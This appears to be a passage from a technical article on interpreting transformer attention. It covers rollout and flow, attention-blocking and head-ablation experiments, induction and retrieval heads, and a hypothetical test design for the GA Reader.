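Word 1's share is now 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.40, or about 0.70, and word 2's is about 0.30. For a deeper model, the multiplication continues through all the layers.

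Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from a later position down to a given word. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. For word 1, the route through position 1 carries 0.55 and the route through position 2 carries 0.40, for a total of 0.95. For word 2, the routes carry 0.05 and 0.45, for a total of 0.50. Attention flow calculates each word's total separately, so the results don't sum to 1. It is also much slower, and Abnar and Zuidema's upper limit on its running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

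They tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They ranked the words using the same kind of replacement test as Mylonas and colleagues, then compared this ranking with the attention from the token that the classifier uses.

| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
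|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

These are average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences. In the later layers, rollout and flow are far better guides than the raw weights, but the raw weights of layer 1 do about as well as either method in layer 6. In this small model, someone who wanted to know which words mattered could have used the first layer's map alone.

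Results on a larger model were much weaker. In a DistilBERT film-review classifier, the last layer's correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also criticises the tests for comparing rollout and flow only with raw attention, and for using no benchmark in which the important words are known independently of the model.

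### What rollout leaves out

Rollout uses only attention weights, so it treats a short value vector like a long one. This matters most where there is a sink. If a token gives the first position 56% of its attention in every layer, as in GPT-2, rollout moves 28% of the share still on other tokens to the first token at each layer. After eight layers, the first token has about 93%, mostly because of attention that may have carried almost nothing. Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods on models without a mask, and warn that in left-to-right models both methods will be biased towards the first tokens unless one corrects for how many tokens each position can see.

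The equal split between attention and the old vector is also an assumption. The 2021 measurements by Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that attention's share in BERT-Base is closer to a fifth than a half. If attention's share is a fifth, word 1 in the example gets about 83% instead of 70%. The share varied a great deal between tokens and layers, so no single number will be right for all of them.

Averaging the heads is a third simplification. Rollout counts every head equally, although one may add long vectors to the hidden state while another attends mostly to the sink. Each head can be followed separately, but Abnar and Zuidema averaged them for simplicity.

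Rollout also skips the feed-forward networks. These work on one position at a time, but by the time they run, a position already contains several words, and the network can strengthen one and weaken another. Suppose a position holds (3, 1), where the 3 comes from word 1 and the 1 from word 2. A feed-forward network that turns this into (0.5, 4) makes word 2 dominant without using attention.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, found that feed-forward networks change the maps. They compared maps of each word's contribution before and after the feed-forward network, measuring the change as 1 minus the rank correlation, so 0 means no change in the ranking. The change averaged 0.21 in BERT-Base and 0.15 in GPT-2, but was much larger in some layers. Normalisation changed the maps more, by 0.27 in BERT-Base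 and 0.38 in GPT-2. The feed-forward networks tended to strengthen links between the pieces of a word or between the words of a fixed expression, and the steps around them partly undid this effect.

Researchers still use rollout, but they describe it more carefully. The 2026 paper *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* applies it to transformers that predict a number, and uses "information flow" to mean only what the rollout calculation encodes, not how the hidden states actually change.

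### Mixing in recurrent readers

In the GA Reader, a recurrent network blends each word with its neighbours before any attention is applied. The next layer's recurrent network then blends the filtered vectors again, so by layer 2 the state at "Geithner" depends on the neighbouring words and on what they attended to in layer 1. The high weight on "us president" in layer 2 could partly come from the nearby word "president", which may well have attended to the same phrase in layer 1. The columns are easier to interpret because each layer encodes the question again from the original word vectors, but each state still includes some information from the surrounding words.

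Rollout can't undo this mixing because it works by multiplying attention matrices, and the recurrent networks that mix the document's words have no attention weights between those words. To trace a row back to its words, a researcher would have to compute gradients, as Brunner and colleagues did for BERT, or change the words and run the reader again.

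## Which experiments can confirm what a map suggests?

A map may suggest that a link between two words contributed to an answer. Researchers test this by changing something inside the model, such as the link or the head that produced it, and measuring the effect on the output. These interventions have confirmed some patterns visible in maps, but the results depend on how researchers make the change.

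### Blocking a link

A programmer can stop "Lamborghini" from attending to "control" by replacing the score for that pair with minus infinity before the softmax. The weight on "control" becomes 0, and the other weights grow so that the row still sums to 1. The programmer can instead set the weight to 0 after the softmax, but this gives the same result only if they then divide the remaining weights by their new total.

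| Intervention | control | driver | officials | Weighted sum of hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | (0.73, 0.19) |
| Score set to minus infinity | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 | (−0.73, 1.19) |
| Weight set to 0, no rescaling | 0 | 0.114 | 0.042 | (−0.11, 0.19) |

With rescaling, the weights on "driver" and "officials" become 6.4 times as large. If the answer changes, the cause may be the extra attention to "driver" rather than the loss of "control". Serrano and Smith's removal test has the same ambiguity. Without rescaling, the other words contribute what they did before, but the weighted sum is less than a third of its original length. The later layers may never have received such a short vector in training, and could fail for that reason alone.

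Blocking also measures something different from attention saliency, which describes a very small change. Wahba and colleagues estimate the effect of a full block from the gradients:

drop in S ≈ Σ αⱼ(gⱼ − ḡ) / (1 − Σ αⱼ), summing over the blocked tokens j

The numerator is the signed saliency, and the denominator accounts for the rescaling. In the earlier saliency example, "control" had the smallest saliency of the three words, at 0.09. The formula gives a drop of −0.55 for blocking it, so S would rise by 0.55, a larger change than blocking either of the other words would cause.

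### Removing a head

The simplest way to remove a head is to replace its output with zeros. This measures everything the head adds to the hidden states, but zero can be far from the head's usual output. Suppose one component of the output is always between 4 and 6, and later layers have adapted to a value of about 5. Setting it to 0 may ruin the answer even if the variation between 4 and 6 carries no useful information. Many researchers therefore substitute the head's average output. Kadem and Zheng (2026) say in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that this lowers the risk of activations that never occur in normal use.

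Some researchers change only an attention head's query. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) points out that this changes where the head attends but the head can still produce an output, so zeroing the output is a stricter test.

Two heads that do the same job may both look unimportant until someone removes them together. The same can happen with two sentences that give the same information.

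### Copying activations from another run

Activation patching takes its replacement values from a real run on a changed input. Suppose a reader answers "Lamborghini", but chooses the speedway after a researcher edits the question. The researcher saves the activations from both runs, then runs the edited question again with one activation, such as a single head's output, copied from the original run. The result shows how much of the original preference comes back:

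share restored = (patched − edited) / (original − edited)

Each term is the score for "Lamborghini" minus the score for the speedway. If the difference is 3 in the original run, −1 in the edited run and 2 after patching, the copied activation restores 3/4 of the effect.

The copied value is realistic, but its combination with the rest of the edited run may not be. The result also depends on the edit. If a head does the same essential work for both questions, copying its output changes nothing, so the test misses its role. A hidden state also includes everything that earlier layers put into it, so a high share doesn't show which layer was responsible.

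### Induction heads

The best-known pattern to pass such tests is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Anthropic, 2022). If a text contains "Timothy Geithner" and later "Timothy" again, an induction head attends from the second "Timothy" to "Geithner" and makes "Geithner" more likely as the next word. To find such heads, the researchers used sequences of 25 random tokens, repeated four times, so that a model could not rely on knowledge of ordinary phrases.

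"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tests whether induction heads explain why language models predict later words in a text better than earlier ones. The researchers measured the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. Early in training, this difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4, just as induction heads formed. Something else could have caused both changes, so the researchers altered the architecture. An induction head normally needs two layers, because it has to know which word came before the one it attends to. When the researchers mixed each token's key with the previous token's key, one layer was enough, and one-layer models developed the ability they otherwise lacked.

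The strongest evidence came from removing heads one at a time in models with up to six layers. For each head, the researchers ran the model once and saved all its attention weights, then ran it again with that head's output set to zero and every other head using its saved weights. This separates the head's contribution to the content of later layers from its influence on where later heads attend. In models without feed-forward networks, almost all the improvement from context came from induction heads.

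Removing most other heads increased the measured improvement. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a damaged model predicts worse in general, so context can improve its predictions more. They consider their evidence only suggestive for small models with feed-forward networks, and they did not remove heads from their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters.

Later work partly fills this gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed all the induction heads in three language models that were learning to predict artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion performed much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

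In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a test of the verbal labels given to attention heads. The team replaced a head's attention scores with the idealised pattern its label describes, then measured how far this repaired the damage from removing the head. For a head labelled "attends to the previous token", the idealised pattern recovered 99% of the loss. For an induction head, a simple rule recovered about 65%, and a rule that also matched two-word sequences recovered another 10%. The label "induction head" was therefore mostly right, but it left out about a quarter of what the head's attention did for the model.

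### Blocked links in factual recall

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied how models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They tested a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 sentences that the model completed correctly.

"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" reports an experiment that stopped the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") by setting those attention scores to minus infinity in all heads at once. Blocking a single layer would not be enough, because the information might already have passed in an earlier one, so the experiment blocked nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and moved this window through the model. In the middle and upper layers, the block reduced the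 probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the sentence, which states the relation, reduced it by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position apparently takes in the relation first and the subject afterwards.

Further experiments looked at what passes along these links. By the time the last position draws on the subject, the subject's last token holds many related words, such as "Marvel" and "Stark" for "Iron Man". Zeroing the output of early feed-forward networks at that token removed about 88% of these words in GPT-2, while zeroing attention there removed less than 30%. When Geva and colleagues converted the subject's hidden state into a ranking of possible next words, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average. It ranked first in the output of the attention layers that retrieved it. A map would show only a line from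 "by" to "Music", not that the attention layer had picked out one fact from many.

The experiment covers only short sentences that the models completed from memory, so it does not show how they read a document. The account may not apply to every model either. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward networks at the subject's last token.

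### Retrieval heads

Tests on longer documents come closer to what a reader model does. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), Wu, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence (the "needle") in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked models about it. One needle was a tip to eat a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park on a sunny day.

A head gets credit for copying a token if its highest weight is on a token of the needle, the sentence hidden in a long text, and the model is producing that same token. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle it copies, averaged over about 600 tests. Only 3 to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and these are called retrieval heads. Masking the top 50, about 5% of all heads, brought every model's score on new needles below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads did much less damage. With retrieval heads masked,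 one model still wrote fluently but gave the wrong answer, recommending a trip to the beach.

They also had GPT-4 write questions about recent news articles, which the tested model could not have memorised. Masking retrieval heads lowered the F1 score by 9.2% and 23.1% in the two reported cases, while masking random heads made no significant difference. These drops are far smaller than on the needle test, which isn't surprising, since the F1 score rewards exact copying but doesn't require it as the needle test does.

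In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead chose heads by how much attention the question's tokens gave to the relevant passage, using 70 realistic examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, masking their top 32 heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 by the original score did much less harm, and only eight heads were on both lists. If masking a set of heads does more harm than masking random ones, that shows the set matters, but not that it is complete or the best one.

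Later studies compared retrieval heads with random heads on several tasks. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) masked 87 heads in OLMo-2 and 58 in Qwen2.5. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) used needle tests with images and text to choose heads, then masked them while a model answered questions about long illustrated documents and slides. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) disabled 50 heads in Qwen3-8B on questions whose answers cannot be copied word for word.

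| Study and test | Nothing masked | Chosen heads masked | Random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, OLMo-2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Qwen2.5 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, long documents | 48.2% | 5.7% | 32.2% |
| *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, slides | 71.2% | 8.9% | 52.6% |
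| Gema and colleagues, non-literal answers | 0.401 | 0.000 | 0.358 to 0.402 |

The illustrated documents are the most relevant case, because the researchers had chosen the heads using a different task. Masking the chosen heads lowered the scores on these documents by 43 and 62 points. Masking random heads also lowered them, by 16 and 19 points, so part of the drop is probably due to general damage to the model.

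Gema and colleagues measure how far the vector a head adds from each position raises the score of the correct answer, which a map does not show. They compare positions inside the needle with the rest of the text. In their illustration, the model must infer "Yuki" from a sentence that mentions the Eiffel Tower. A map would wrongly pick out a head that puts a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" but adds nothing that favours "Yuki". Another head puts a weight of only 0.08 there but adds 1.3 to the score for "Yuki".

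Disabling the 50 heads chosen by the researchers' method in Qwen3-8B brought the score to zero, while disabling 50 heads chosen by the original retrieval score left it at 0.292. Disabling the first set also cut accuracy on MuSiQue's multi-step questions from 0.55 to 0.08, but left arithmetic and recall of memorised facts intact. To test whether removing any heads that favour the right answer would do the same damage, the researchers also disabled heads that favoured it just as strongly, but mainly from positions outside the needle. This did little harm. In Gemma-3-27B, however, a version of the method that used only attention weights found heads whose removal did more damage.

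Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found that the active retrieval heads change from one word to the next. Llama 3.1 8B used about 13 retrieval heads at a time, but 238 of its 1,024 heads served as one at some point. At each step, the researchers ran the model, noted which heads were copying, masked them and ran the step again. Other heads then took over some of the copying, including 4.5 to 7 of the model's 20 usual retrieval heads once the researchers had masked five or more heads. Accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0.0 by the time they had masked 20. The test is biased towards these heads over a fixed list, though, because the researchers selected them for copying the same word on which they then tested them.

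### More attention without better results

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tried adding attention instead of blocking it. They hypothesised that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks relay context across a sentence. If so, more attention to these tokens should help a model use words from further back. They added a constant of up to 2 to the attention scores of all such tokens, in every head and layer.

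With the largest constant, the average weight on these tokens rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B (a relative increase of 16%) and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B (a relative increase of 24%). GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B did up to 2.82 points better over short distances and up to 1.53 points worse over long ones, which roughly cancelled out. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5.03 points, but it was tested with only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does rather than controlling it.

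The test may not have changed attention much. It measured the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, although some of the most important null results are for distances of 40 to 90. The rise, 16 to 24%, is also small for such a large constant. In a row where the boosted tokens have 30% of the attention, adding 2 to their scores should raise their share to 76%. A rise as small as the one measured would be expected if they already had about 80%. The intervention was also very broad. Pushing every head towards every comma could easily do nothing useful even if a few particular links are essential, as the work on retrieval heads suggests.

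Adding actual commas at likely clause boundaries did help. At a distance of 80 tokens in GPT-2, it reduced the probability of the target word by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for random words inserted at random places. Dangal and Shakya suggest that a new comma gives the model another position at which to compute, whereas extra attention only draws more on existing positions. This is plausible, but the commas and the random words also went into different places, which could explain the difference.

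A further experiment supports their conclusion less well than they suggest. They hid a fact among three similar ones and tested whether the models preferred the right name. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B did so 84.0% of the time and LLaMA-3.2-1B 58.5%. Attention fades less with distance in OPT-1.3B, so we would expect it to score higher if attention mattered. They instead say the result is the opposite of what fading attention would predict.

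### Why a head attended where it did

A map shows that two positions had a high score, but not which information in them produced it. With an induction head, even the column label is misleading. When the second "Timothy" attends to "Geithner", the score hardly depends on the word "Geithner". An earlier head has copied "Timothy" into that position, and the induction head matches the copy. Olsson and colleagues established this for small models by splitting the score into terms, one for each route through the earlier heads.

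In large models there are far too many routes to read this way. Anthropic's work in 2025 on tracing attention through feature interactions splits the hidden states into features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's vector space that tends to stand for one recognisable thing. The split works because a dot product of sums is a sum of dot products:

(q₁ + q₂) · (k₁ + k₂) = q₁·k₁ + q₁·k₂ + q₂·k₁ + q₂·k₂

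Suppose a transformer is answering the Geithner question, and the blank attends to "Geithner" with a score of 3. An invented breakdown might look like this:

| Feature at the blank | "is being quoted" at "Geithner" | "near the word president" at "Geithner" |
|---|---|---|
| "needs a speaker" | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| "near the word president" | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Here most of the score comes from matching a speaker to a quotation. If the 2.1 and the 0.6 were swapped, the map would be identical, but the head would mainly be matching nearby words. These are close to the two explanations that the original Geithner map could not separate.

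A term in the breakdown that is the same for every token in the row has no effect on the weights, so the terms need to be compared across tokens. Features also reproduce a hidden state only approximately, and people name them by looking at examples, so the names can mislead, as neuron names can. Even a correct breakdown explains only where the head attended, and an intervention is still needed to test whether the answer depended on it.

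### A design for testing the GA Reader claim

These methods could test Dhingra and colleagues' claim that the GA Reader finds one clue in layer 1 and another in layer 2, then combines them. The study described below is hypothetical.

The researchers would draw a random sample of 1,000 questions from the Who Did What test set. Two people who had not seen any maps would mark the clues in each question, meaning the phrases that help to identify the answer. The researchers would exclude questions with fewer than two clues and report how many they excluded. They would use some of the remaining questions to settle the details of the experiment and keep at least 300 for the test itself. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) separates its data in this way, for example by choosing attention heads on 167 inputs and testing them on 83 others.

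For each question, clue A is the one the winning candidate weights most in layer 1, and clue B is the one it weights most in layer 2. Before drawing any maps, the researchers would predict that A and B differ in at least 60% of questions, and that A matters mainly through layer 1 and B mainly through layer 2. The 60% threshold is arbitrary, and with 300 questions the margin of error is about 6 percentage points.

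Each question would be edited to make three more versions, one without clue A, one without clue B and one without both. In the Geithner question, "several proposals" could replace "higher financial regulatory standards". To remove the other clue, "a colleague" would have to replace both "US president" and "Barack Obama", since either gives the same information. The experiment would measure the margin, which is the logarithm of the right answer's probability divided by the probability of the most likely wrong answer. Accuracy alone would miss much of the effect, because the GA Reader often picks the right name even when given the wrong question.

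**Blocked attention.** The researchers would block attention to each clue in layer 1 and in layer 2 separately, for every document token. If they blocked it only for the candidates, the recurrent network could bring the clue in from neighbouring words. They would use minus infinity, because zeroing weights without rescaling would shrink the question vector, and the GA Reader multiplies every document token by that vector. Invented results show what to look for:

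| Blocked link | Drop in margin that fits the claim | Drop in margin that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Clue A in layer 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Clue A in layer 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Clue B in layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Clue B in layer 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In the last column, both clues matter, but neither is tied to a particular layer. Clue A has a high weight in layer 1 by definition, so blocking it there disturbs the model more than blocking a low-weight phrase would, whatever the clue means. As a control, the researchers therefore also need to block phrases that have similar weights but were not marked as clues.

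Blocking can't remove a clue completely, because the network that reads the question spreads the clue's information to neighbouring words. But a clue can reach the GA Reader's answer by only three routes: the question vectors in layer 1, those in layer 2, and the hidden state at the blank in the last layer. The researchers could run the question without clue A, copy the activations from one route into a run on the full question, and see how much of the clue's effect disappears. This works for layers 1 and 2 even if removing the clue changes the question's length, because they have one question vector per document token.

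Researchers would repeat every experiment on ten copies of the model, each trained from a different random start. They would predict that the division of labour appears in at least eight copies, though the layer that handles a given kind of clue may differ between copies.

Any of these results would count against the claim:

- A and B are the same phrase in most questions, or differ just as often for candidates that the model rejects.
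- Blocking a clue does no more harm than blocking other phrases with similar weights.
- Each clue has about the same effect through both layers.
- Most of the effect of both clues comes through the hidden state at the blank, which the early maps don't show.
- The pattern appears in only a few of the ten copies.
- Removing either clue changes little but removing both changes a lot, which would mean that the model treats them as alternatives and has no need to combine them.
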